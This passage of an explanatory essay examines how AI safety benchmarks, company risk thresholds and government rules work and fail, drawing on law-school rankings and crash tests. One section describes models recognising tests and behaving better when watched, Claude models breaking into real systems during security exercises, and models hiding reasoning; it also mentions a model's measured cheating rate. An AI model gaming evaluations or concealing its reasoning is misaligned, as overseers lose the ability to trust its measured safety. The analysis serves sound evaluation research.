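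Even a clear numerical limit wouldn't fully answer Mowshowitz. Anthropic has another threshold, for models that greatly accelerate research. One reason it gave for saying that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed it was that the company saw no sustained doubling of its AI progress due to AI. Mowshowitz thinks Mythos 5.2 should have triggered this threshold. He cites an estimate by METR that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times and possibly by as much as 3. That estimate is too uncertain to show whether the company has passed a doubling.

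The clearest outside examination of how Anthropic applies CB-2 is *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, which concerns the previous model. The review agrees with the company's conclusion but finds that it depends too much on the opinions of a few people. Only three experts rated the model's help with chemical weapons. Two thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0 out of 4. Replacing one of the three could change the result a good deal.

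The review raises two more objections. First, it estimates that human participants in an automated test of designing RNA, a molecule that carries genetic information, had two to ten times the model's resources, so a low score might mean that the model needed more resources. Second, Anthropic had not disclosed any outside assessment of the biology decision, although it gave outsiders a similar version of the model to test for other risks. The company has since given evaluators from METR employee-like access, but that alone doesn't provide a second opinion on biology.

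The definition of the threshold had also changed. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record of changes to company policies, reports that the earlier wording focused on help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Anthropic calls the new wording a clarification. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the new wording covers only whether a model can substitute for scarce experts and leaves out other ways it could help develop a new weapon.

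The difference could matter in a close case. When Anthropic assessed Mythos 5 earlier in 2026, it said that the model fell short of CB-2 but that this was "a much less clear judgment" than before. It also thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, which is closer to the old wording than the new one. The company may have reached the right answer under both wordings, but the public can't tell from the word "clarification".

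### Safeguards below the threshold

Anthropic applied extra limits on biology research to Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, even though it judged that neither model had crossed CB-2. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, only vetted organisations get access to Mythos 5.2, and by default the company keeps their data for 30 days for safety monitoring.

*Do AI Biorisk Thresholds Need Intermediate Warning Levels* argues that many decisions now fall in this grey area, and proposes warning levels between CB-1 and CB-2. Each would track whether a model had removed some of the obstacles to making a weapon. A model might trigger one safeguard when it can reliably correct a failed experiment and another when it can choose between designs as well as a specialist. This would partly answer Mowshowitz's question, because outsiders could see what the next step was, but it would also create more boundaries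 to argue about.

A threshold is useful only if the safeguards it triggers actually run. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a news article (Constantin, 2026), reports that Anthropic's filters for biological weapons were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. The company disclosed this itself and downgraded a verdict it had given in February. Contractors are a smaller and better-known group than the public, so the gap was probably less dangerous than the same failure on a public website. But a regulator who checked only the test scores and the written policy would have missed it.

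### A trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with or without AI models from mid-2025. Both groups could use the internet, and both did hands-on laboratory tasks that together resembled the steps for producing a virus from its genetic material.

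The models made no significant difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the group without AI (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from a drop of 9 percentage points to a rise of 6, and a rise of 6 would nearly double the success rate. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. For growing cells, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference just short of the usual standard of significance.

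This trial and Anthropic's exercise have nearly opposite strengths. Hong and colleagues compared similar groups and counted what people achieved in the laboratory, where a contaminated dish can ruin a good plan. Anthropic's participants gave their own estimates of what they could have done without the model, and such estimates are often wrong. In a 2025 experiment by METR, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them by 19%.

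But the trial tested novices, so it bears on CB-1 much more than on CB-2. Whether beginners can grow cells is weak evidence of whether a well-funded team still needs a world expert. The models were also well over a year old when Anthropic made its decision on Mythos 5.2. Careful trials take months, and new models now arrive every few weeks or months, so an AI laboratory that waited for such evidence would always be deciding about an older model. The most practical use of these trials may be to check whether the quicker tests predict what happens in a biology laboratory. If models keep improving on virology questions while novices with AI keep failing at the laboratory work, a high score on the questions should count for less.

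### What governments require

Four frameworks matter most for the companies discussed here. The European Union's AI Act imposes legal obligations on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who can show compliance by following its voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The US government set up a voluntary testing framework under an executive order of June 2026.

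| Rule | What companies must or may do | Numbers that it fixes | Who sets the safety limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Write a safety framework, test for severe risks and send a report to the EU's AI Office before release | The AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ training operations | The company, subject to official scrutiny |
| SB 53 | Publish a framework and a report on each new model; protect whistleblowers | 10²⁶ training operations; $500 million in revenue for the main duties; 15 days to report incidents | The company |
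| RAISE Act | Publish a framework and report serious incidents | $500 million in revenue; 72 hours to report incidents | The company |
| US testing framework | Give the government early access to leading models | Up to 30 days before release | No published limit |

None of them sets a required score on a safety benchmark. Their numerical thresholds mostly determine which companies the rules cover, based on revenue or the number of calculations needed to train a model, and how quickly those companies must act. Such thresholds are much easier to check than a claim about danger. The legislation Anthropic proposed in June 2026 takes the same approach. It would cover companies whose models need more than 10²⁵ calculations to train and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic adds that a threshold based on capabilities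 may make sense later, as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

The EU Code goes furthest in making companies define their limits. Signatories must divide each severe risk into measurable tiers, explain which tier would be unacceptable and leave a margin for error. They must cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. If the risk is unacceptable, they can't put the model on the market. But each company writes its own tiers, so two companies could judge similar models differently and both follow the Code.

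In California, a large developer must publish how it decides whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It must then follow what it has published. The state can penalize a company for breaking or misrepresenting its own rules, but not for choosing lenient ones. New York's legislature first passed a stronger version of RAISE that would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law relies on publication and reporting instead.

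The penalties are small relative to the possible gains. A first violation of RAISE can cost up to $1 million, at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company large enough to be covered. In the second game, a penalty that small would hardly change the decision. Under the AI Act, the EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict or withdraw a model, which a laboratory would find harder to treat as a business expense.

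Leaving out a fixed score avoids some of the trouble that credit ratings caused. No single grade determines access to the market, and lawmakers don't have to choose a benchmark that may be obsolete in a year. A legal pass mark could easily encourage one-off evaluation of models, which *AI Benchmarks* criticises. But the current rules give companies little help in coordinating. A laboratory can read a rival's framework and still not know whether the rival would hold back a model that the laboratory would.

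The federal framework has the opposite problem, because the government can stop a release but hasn't said what would make it do so. The executive order expressly creates no licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and access returned only on 1 July. Anthropic announced that it had restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations after the government approved. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

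This licence differs from Partnoy's in that nobody can buy it from a rating agency. Bond issuers also knew which grade they needed. In early November, a laboratory preparing its next model could not know which test result might lead the government to intervene because, according to the news site The Information, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

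## How published scores change the models and companies they measure

A laboratory that knows which number a regulator or customer will look at has a reason to improve that number. Social scientists use the term reactivity for a change in behaviour caused by being measured. People who publish safety scores usually want some reactivity, because they hope companies will improve their products. But a company may also find a way to raise its score without changing the product much. Law school rankings and crash tests provide examples of both.

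### Law schools that worked on their rank

In 1990 the magazine U.S. News & World Report began ranking American law schools every year. *Reverse Engineering and Emotional Attachments as Mechanisms Mediating the Effects of Quantification* (Espeland, 2016) gives the weights in the ranking formula: 40% for reputation among academics and practising lawyers, 25% for selectivity, 20% for graduates' success in finding jobs and passing the bar exam, and 15% for resources such as library books and spending per student. The staff who designed the formula had no training in statistics or education. They applied the same formula to schools that train corporate lawyers and schools that train public defenders.

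In *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder draw on 136 interviews with law school administrators and faculty to identify two mechanisms by which rankings change schools. One is the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which people act on a ranking and so help to make it true. Few of the people who fill in the reputation surveys know much about most of the schools, so they may rely on the last ranking they saw. Students use rankings too. *Fear of Falling*, a companion report by Sauder and Espeland (2007), found that a school's rank significantly affected how many people applied, how many elite students applied and how many of those admitted enrolled. A school that drops several places because of a trivial change in its figures may lose some of its best applicants, which then makes its figures worse.

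The other mechanism is commensuration, in which a common scale makes people notice differences they would otherwise have ignored. The schools' scores are so close that tiny changes can move a school many places. For years the magazine put the top 50 schools in a tier of their own, so a dean could care a great deal about the difference between 50th and 51st place even if students would not have noticed it in the classroom.

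Schools responded by moving money, changing staff duties and manipulating the figures. Many spent more on scholarships for applicants who would improve their statistics, and on marketing to the people who fill in the surveys, even when administrators doubted this was a good use of money. Careers staff had to find out what every graduate was doing, which left less time for helping graduates find work. Some schools counted any job at all as a success, hired their own unemployed graduates until the count was over, or paid firms to take them on.

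Selectivity was also easy to manipulate. If a school admits 300 of 1,500 applicants, its acceptance rate is 20%. If it persuades another 500 people to apply and rejects them all, the rate falls to 15%, and the school looks more selective even though it has the same students.

Espeland expects more gaming when the rewards are large, the results are public and the number only loosely reflects the quality it stands for. A school can influence a survey much faster than it can earn a better reputation. She expects less gaming when people consider the measure legitimate and have time to make real improvements. She thinks the year law schools had between rankings was already too short, and AI companies often have only weeks or months between models.

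Most of this evidence comes from people whose schools the magazine ranked, and many of them resented the rankings. A minority thought that rankings had improved their schools. Sauder and Espeland also interviewed 30 administrators at business schools, which several publications rank. The deans said that having several rankings made small changes in any one of them matter less and made outsiders more sceptical. The growing number of AI safety scoreboards could have the same effect, giving a company less reason to game any one of them but also less reason to worry about a bad result.

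### Stronger on the driver's side

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, crashes new cars and rates them good, acceptable, marginal or poor. In 2012 it introduced the small overlap test, in which a car hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles an hour with only the outer 25% of its front, much as if its corner had hit a tree. The institute tested only the driver's side, because the passenger seat is often empty. By 2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three quarters of these then earned a good rating.

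Mueller and Nolan (2016), in *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses*, tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs that all had good driver-side ratings. Only the Hyundai Tucson would have earned a good passenger-side rating. Three would have been rated acceptable, two marginal and one poor. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) describes the worst result, for the Toyota RAV4. The crash pushed the structure as much as 13 inches further into the cabin than on the driver side, and the door came open.

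Not every difference came from a weaker structure. The Buick Encore was equally strong on both sides and missed a good rating because the dummy's head slid between two airbags. But four of the seven SUVs were clearly weaker on the passenger's side. Nobody had cheated, and the institute had even encouraged manufacturers to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more vehicles quickly.

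The institute also put the RAV4 and one other SUV through its older test, in which 40% of the front hits the barrier, and found little difference between the left and right sides. Testers in countries that drive on the left run that test on the opposite side, so a manufacturer that sells the same car worldwide has to strengthen both sides. At that time only IIHS ran the small overlap test.

In 2017 the institute began rating the passenger's side and required a good or acceptable result for its highest award. Autoblog (2017) reported that 10 of the first 13 midsize cars earned a good rating. By 2023, according to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023), virtually every vehicle the institute tested was rated good on both sides. When the programme began, about 10% were rated good on the driver's side and 40% poor.

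The gains also appear in real crashes. The same study found that drivers of vehicles rated good were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of vehicles rated poor, after adjusting for vehicle type, vehicle weight and driver characteristics. The figure for vehicles rated acceptable was 11%, so most of the benefit came from getting out of the bottom grades. The estimate covers all frontal crashes because federal records don't identify the small overlap ones, where the benefit is probably larger. IIHS (2025) puts the difference between good and poor ratings on the institute's original 1995 test at 46% in head-on crashes between similar vehicles.

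IIHS (2026) estimates that vehicle improvements made in response to five of its tests saved 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024. Its researchers compared death rates for vehicles with different ratings, then calculated how many more people would have died if the share of vehicles with good ratings had never risen. This method credits the tests with the whole rise, though regulation and ordinary engineering progress would presumably have produced some of it. The institute was also assessing its own programme, but even half the estimated number would be a very large benefit.

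### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The economist Charles Goodhart noticed something similar in monetary policy. In his own account, reposted on a blog as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he recalls that central banks in the early 1970s tried to control inflation by setting targets for the money supply. Each country chose the measure of money whose relationship with national income had been steadiest. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the measures that had become targets seemed to be the worst affected. Goodhart told a conference in Sydney that year that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ..." He meant it partly as a joke. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave it its best-known form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

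The psychologist Donald Campbell stated a broader law in the same decade: "The more any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making ...", and the more likely it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor." One of his examples was a teaching experiment in Texarkana, where companies earned more if their pupils' test scores rose, and they taught the answers to questions on the final test. Campbell thought that under normal teaching, achievement tests could be good indicators of what children know, but that they lost this value once the scores became the goal.

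Goodhart's law is about a measure becoming less informative. Campbell's law adds that the activity being measured can also get worse. The small overlap test fits Goodhart's law fairly well, since a strong driver's side was presumably better evidence of a strong passenger's side before manufacturers began to strengthen one without the other. But nothing suggests that passengers became less safe than they were before 2012. Law schools fit Campbell's law better, because careers staff who were busy collecting statistics had less time for students.

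Goodhart adds that authorities who set a target often want to show they have met it, and may overlook manipulation that helps them do so. An AI laboratory that sets its own safety threshold and tests its own model is in the same position.

### Training towards the test

The most direct way to raise a safety score is to train the model on the test items, as the companies in Texarkana did with their pupils. Suppose the developers of the invented chatbot, which gave harmful help on 5 of 400 requests, train it to refuse those five. Its attack success rate on the same 400 requests falls from 1.25% to zero. The published score doesn't show whether the chatbot has learned something general about dangerous requests, which would make it safer, or has learned only to refuse those five. If it has learned only to refuse those five, it will still give harmful help on about five of another 400 requests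 chosen at random.

A company can also train a model on the kind of task a test contains without using the test's actual items. Stanford AIMS Lab doesn't consider this cheating, though it can distort rankings. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2025), Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt proposed correcting for this by giving every model the same extra training on the task before comparing them. When they did this with tests of general knowledge and arithmetic, much of the newer models' apparent advantage over older ones disappeared.

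Training a model to resist a known type of attack is often what a company should do. The danger is that the company neglects attacks that the benchmark leaves out. Car manufacturers who strengthened the driver's side to do well in a crash test made drivers safer, but some of them neglected the passenger's side.

Hidden test items can reveal part of the problem. MLCommons, for example, could compare a chatbot's results on AILuminate's practice prompts with its results on the hidden ones. A large gap would suggest that the developer had trained the chatbot on the practice set. But both sets come from the same pool, so a chatbot that has learned to recognise the pool's style would do well on both. To find weaknesses outside the pool, testers need to change the test itself, as the institute did when it crashed the other side of the car.

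### Publishing the best of ten

A laboratory can improve its published score without improving any model. Suppose it trains ten variants of a chatbot, each with a true failure rate of 2%, and tests each one on a different random set of 400 harmful requests. The scores will differ by chance, with a standard deviation of:

√(0.02 × 0.98 / 400) = 0.007, or 0.7 percentage points

If the laboratory publishes only the best score among its variants, that score will usually overstate that variant's performance. The table gives the average overstatement when the variants are equally good, assuming that chance differences are normally distributed.

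| Variants tested | Average advantage of the best score, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

With ten variants, the laboratory would on average report a failure rate of about 1%, half the true rate. The gap is smaller if all ten are tested on the same 400 requests, because they then share some of the luck. If r is the correlation between the variants' scores, the gap is multiplied by √(1 − r), so a correlation of 0.75 would halve it.

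A laboratory can do all this without being dishonest. Releasing the variant that did best is natural, and if the variants really differ, the winner will probably be better than average. The mistake is to publish the winner's score from the test that selected it. If the laboratory in the example tested the winner on 400 fresh requests, it would on average get 2% again.

One well-documented example is from outside safety testing. On the website Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 variants there before releasing its Llama 4 models. Even if all 27 had been equally good, the highest score would have been about two standard deviations above that variant's true level by chance.

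Companies can also choose which benchmark results to publish. A company that runs ten benchmarks and reports only its three most flattering scores misleads its customers without lying. Kaiyom and colleagues found in 2024 that safety results were missing, which is consistent with selective reporting, but the companies may never have run the tests.

### Capability gains presented as safety

A company may also take credit for safety progress it would have made anyway. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether safety benchmarks measured anything distinct from a model's general ability.

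They first collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of ability in areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They reduced each model's 12 results to one capabilities score with principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted combination of results on which the models differ most. This one score accounted for about 71% of the variation between the models. Then they put the models in order of capability and in order of their results on each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two orders matched. With no ties, the formula for this measure, Spearman's correlation, is:

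1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The correlation is 100% if the two orders are identical and −100% if they are opposite. If two rankings of five models differ only in that the top two are swapped, it is 90%.

Two of the benchmarks were popular measures of alignment, meaning how well a model's answers match what people want. MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that a language model grades, had a correlation of 78.7% with capability, and Chatbot Arena had one of 62.1%. For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, and the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, the two American college entrance exams, have one of 81.5%. MT-Bench was therefore about as closely related to general ability as one ability test is to another. Both benchmarks had almost the same correlation with the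 amount of computing used to train each model as with capability, at 79.8% for MT-Bench and 61.5% for Chatbot Arena.

Ren and colleagues concluded that a company could raise its scores on some safety benchmarks by training a larger model, then advertise the result as progress on safety. They call this safetywashing. The correlations they found between general capability and benchmark scores show that companies could do this, but not how often they did.

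How much a safety score's correlation with general ability matters depends on who is reading the score. A hospital buying a chatbot has little reason to care whether its safer answers come from safety research or from a larger model. A foundation deciding which research to fund should care a great deal, because companies would have built the larger model without its money. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good. A rule that counts every reply containing the word "hibiscus" as undesirable would be useless even if its scores had no correlation with ability.

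The study describes models from 2024 and earlier, and later results are more mixed. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues needed three factors to explain the results of 192 models, whereas one factor should explain most of the differences if safety benchmarks mostly measured general ability. FAR.AI found that Grok 4.5 resisted jailbreaks no better than Grok 4.3 in four of five areas. The highest cheating rate METR recorded for a public model came from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the strongest models of its time. General progress evidently doesn't improve every kind of safety, and it can make some kinds worse, since a model that knows more biology can give more help with a biological weapon.

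### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a car in a crash test, a language model can often detect that it is being tested, and some models behave differently when they do. The nearest precedent is Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected official emissions tests and fully switched on the pollution controls only during them, as American regulators revealed in 2015. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, whereas a language model can learn the signs of a test in training without anyone intending it. Test scenarios, for example, are often tidier or more dramatic than what real users write.

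Suppose a model misbehaves 1% of the time when it recognises a test and 5% of the time when it doesn't. If it recognises 80% of the tests, its score will be:

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.8%

If the next version behaves in the same way but recognises 95% of the tests, its measured failure rate will fall by a third, to 1.2%. The failure rate for users will still be about 5%, because the model takes their requests to be real.

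Reports from 2026 suggest that this is a practical problem. In October the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, described replaying a security test in which a Claude model had attacked a real software project. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but statements that they were being tested also appeared more often in their output. Their behaviour may have improved, they may have become better at detecting tests, or both.

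A model can also behave worse because it believes it is being tested. Anthropic reported in September that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security exercises, after testers told them that everything was simulated. A model may be willing to do things it would otherwise refuse to do if it thinks they are simulated. But this can't be the whole explanation, because in the UK institute's replay, the model attacked no less often when it was told that its target was a real, unrelated person.

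Testers can search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but finding none is weak evidence that the model didn't notice the test. The UK institute reported in December that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have more control over what their reasoning shows. Testers can also suppress the patterns inside a model that represent the idea of being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. When Anthropic did this to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, misbehaviour increased in some tests. Tests that closely resemble real conversations should also be harder to recognise.

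### When the best models all score alike

Even without these problems, a benchmark becomes less useful for choosing a model once all the leading models get similar scores. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when it no longer reliably separates the best models and their scores are close to the highest observed. They found that 29 of 60 benchmarks were saturated, and that saturation was more common in older ones. These benchmarks mostly test knowledge, reasoning and programming, so the proportion may differ for safety benchmarks.

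They calculate saturation from the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅. SE is the standard error of the gap, a measure of how much it could vary by chance:

- R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE
- saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with chance variation. Suppose the best chatbot refuses 98% of 400 harmful requests and the fifth best refuses 96%. Akhtar and colleagues would calculate the standard error as if there were only 20 requests, the square root of 400, so that a few very large benchmarks don't dominate the analysis. The standard error is then 5.4 percentage points and the index is 0.87, which they call high saturation. Using all 400 requests, the index would be 0.06, which counts as low.

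This choice also greatly affected their results. When they used the full number of test items, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, though the order from least to most saturated changed little. The finding that older benchmarks are more saturated is therefore probably more reliable than the figure of nearly half.

Saturation can be a sign of success. By the time the institute updated or retired its older crash tests, virtually every new car earned a good rating in them. That rating no longer helps a buyer choose between two cars, but both cars still protect their drivers. In Koyejo's terms, the test no longer works as a compass but may still be sound as a certificate. The institute moved on to harder tests, including one in 2022 with a dummy in the back seat. A safety benchmark on which every leading chatbot gets a perfect score could likewise remain a minimum requirement,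 provided that the chatbots haven't memorised it.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that validity is something that gets used up and that people have to keep paying to replace. In their model:

score = true quality + bias + noise / B

If a benchmark's validity halves, the random part of its score doubles. Each test item contributes to validity according to how well it separates the leading models. An item stops separating them when they can handle it easily, or when they have seen it, or something very similar, in training. Eventually only the hardest items are informative, and few experts can write new ones. A benchmark's producer also receives only part of its value to society, so Esposito and Zhang expect private companies to spend too little on replacements.

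They recommend keeping the current test items secret while publishing who runs the benchmark, how its experts are chosen and when old items are retired. Espeland reports that U.S. News similarly stopped revealing all the weights in its job statistics to make them harder for schools to game.

Akhtar and colleagues found no sign that private test sets resist saturation better than public ones, but only four of their 60 benchmarks were private, too few to show much. Keeping test items private makes them harder to memorise, but memorisation is only one cause of saturation. Models can still saturate a private test by becoming more capable.

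The weakest part of the argument is its evidence. Esposito and Zhang assume the relationships in their model and don't estimate how fast real benchmarks lose validity. Their data come from micro1, a company that recruits professionals for AI training and evaluation. People doing the hardest quarter of tasks there earned a premium about 28 percentage points higher than those doing the easiest quarter, which supports the claim that such expertise is scarce. Experts' large advantage over random search in FAR.AI's experiment on Grok 4.5 also supports it. If difficult safety tests depend on such experts, keeping a benchmark useful will be expensive.

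### Whether published scores have improved safeguards

The crash-test institute can point to 97 redesigned vehicles, but there is very little public evidence that a published safety score has led an AI company to strengthen its safeguards. Safeguards have improved, though the known examples have other plausible explanations.

OpenAI's October 2025 work on conversations about suicide and self-harm followed an August lawsuit over a teenager's death, and the company measured its progress with its own tests. The best-defended models became much harder for the UK institute's experts to break, but the institute also works with companies privately. Some companies had also already promised stronger safeguards for models that could help with biological weapons. xAI fixed many of Grok's weaknesses on biological weapons between versions 4.3 and 4.5, but version 4.5 already existed when FAR.AI launched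 its leaderboard. The Artificial Analysis index and Gray Swan's tracker appeared only in December 2026, too recently to have influenced any model on them.

Private reports of specific weaknesses may well do more than public scores, because they show engineers what to fix. A public score could still lead a company to assign engineers to the work. Outsiders would have trouble seeing this, because companies rarely explain why they change a safeguard.

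FAR.AI could check whether its leaderboard affects safeguards by repeating its July tests on later versions of Grok and Gemini, the two model families that were cheap to attack. It would help to also test some randomly chosen kinds of misuse at the same time and keep those results private. If safeguards improved more against the published kinds of misuse, the leaderboard would be a likely reason, and the difference would show how much the companies had neglected the rest. If they improved equally against both, customers would be safer, but FAR.AI couldn't tell whether its leaderboard had contributed.

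## Reporting separate results for separate decisions

Many of the problems described so far arose because people used a score for a decision it didn't suit. The payment card industry used a measure of severity as a limit on risk, and a news site presented results from unusually hard conversations as a measure of accuracy in a crisis. Several proposals try to prevent this by giving each group a result suited to its decision, all drawn from the same evidence.

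### Naming the decision

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) argues that validity depends on the claim someone makes from a score, so one test can support a narrow claim but not a broad one. It quotes the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who wrote in 1955 that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences".

Their method starts by asking whether the claim concerns something directly measurable, such as accuracy on a certain kind of question, or an abstract property, such as reasoning. The next step is to ask whether the test measured that same thing. If it didn't, someone has to show that the result predicts it. The invented chatbot that gave harmful help on 5 of 400 requests could prompt at least three claims:

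| Claim | Evidence needed besides the score |
|---|---|
| It will fail on about 1.25% of similar requests | The 400 requests are a random and large enough sample |
| It will rarely give customers harmful help | The requests resemble what customers ask, and the score predicts failures in actual use |
| It is safe | A definition of safety, agreement with other measures of it, and a check that the score doesn't mostly reflect something else, such as general ability |

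Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* turns the method into three questions for policymakers, starting with what exactly someone is claiming. A laboratory could easily state which decisions each published score supports. But it would be judging its own evidence, and Salaudeen and colleagues admit that their ratings of how well a test supports a claim are subjective. They also point out that a decision based on a perfectly measured property can still be bad if the cut-off doesn't reflect the consequences of a mistake.

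### From a failure rate to its consequences

Yu and colleagues make ten recommendations for designing safety benchmarks. Designers should say which risks a benchmark leaves out, which only 72 of the 210 they reviewed did. They should also record the exact versions of the model, instructions and grader, justify their levels of severity, and involve the people whom the harms affect. One recommendation is especially useful for separating decisions, because it converts a refusal rate into an estimate of how often a harmful request gets through:

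calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests of that kind

Yu and colleagues apply the formula to Claude 3 Haiku, an old Anthropic model, taking the shares from WildChat's real conversations.

| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Requests not refused, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
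| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,533 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,014 |

The last column follows the formula, but Yu and colleagues print different figures for the last two categories, apparently by mistake. A manager deciding where to assign moderators could use these frequencies, but they don't measure severity, and they include every request the model didn't refuse, even those it answered safely.

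A second example, about American teenagers in distress, takes severity into account. In scenarios about suicide attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 each gave replies rated below "good" 12.5% of the time. Yu and colleagues estimate that the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol is about 14 times as great because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. A parent choosing between the two products should look at the equal failure rates, while a health department deciding which company to approach first should care more about the total potential harm. The estimate of that total is much less certain, because it depends on guesses about how many teenagers use each product and how often, and because the language model that graded the replies agreed exactly with an expert on only 77% of 30 samples.

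Yu and colleagues also estimate that copyright failures might cost a medium-sized company about $14,000 a year. They multiply a 0.6% failure rate by the share of requests that are relevant attacks (1%), the chance that a failure leads to a lawsuit (0.2%), 3.6 million requests a year and average damages of $31,591. Each input is rough, but a company's lawyers can see which ones to question.

### Testing with the people who will use the system

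Few evaluations look at how people use AI. Weidinger and colleagues cite a finding that, by December 2023, fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations took account of interactions between people and the system. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) describes FRAME, a project at Virginia State University that aims to evaluate such interactions on a large scale.

FRAME plans to have thousands of people carry out realistic tasks with commercial AI systems and report what they did, including when they corrected the AI's work or gave up on it. A program will run the same tasks through scripted conversations, much as a benchmark does. Comparing the results should show what the scripted test missed. A transport company, for example, could learn which route-planning steps it can automate and where dispatchers still need to check the work. FRAME would then turn the records into separate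 indicators, such as how much work people had to redo and whether some groups had to work harder than others.

This plan has yet to produce results, and it suits some risks better than others. FRAME will use harmless stand-in tasks for dangerous situations, which is the right way to treat volunteers but may reveal little about how a suicidal person would use a chatbot.

Rare and serious harms also require monitoring after release, as they do in medicine. Weidinger and colleagues describe how reports from doctors, patients and manufacturers helped reveal heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination. The finding led to a warning and adjusted dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17, the group most affected. A single side-effect rate for the whole population would have been much less useful to this group.

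### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain has long required safety cases for nuclear plants. It extended the requirement to offshore oil and gas platforms after the 1988 Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people. The operator writes the safety case and the regulator examines it.

A safety case for the invented chatbot might claim that it is safe enough for adults to use in English. This would depend on four smaller claims:

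- It rarely gives harmful help in tests.
- The tests resemble real use.
- The filters used in the tests are also running in the product.
- Staff will notice new kinds of failure and fix them quickly.

The benchmark score supports only the first claim. If the conclusion requires all four, and a reviewer is 90% sure of each and treats them as independent, the reviewer should be only about 66% sure that they all hold (0.9⁴). Writing out the argument this way helps an engineer see which claim needs more work and a regulator see which one to challenge.

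Other safety cases rely less on test scores. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) distinguishes four kinds of argument: that an AI system cannot cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, that the system is trustworthy, and that credible AI advisers consider it safe.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report contained something close to a safety case. METR (2026) reviewed the section arguing that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. According to the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions. They tried to mark each conclusion that depended on evidence the public couldn't see.

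A safety case can also end up justifying a decision that people have already made. In 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Its safety case had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave's official *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work largely as paperwork. An AI company keen to release a model has a similar incentive to look only for supporting evidence, so a reviewer should look for evidence against the claim that the model is safe.

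### Evaluators inside the laboratories

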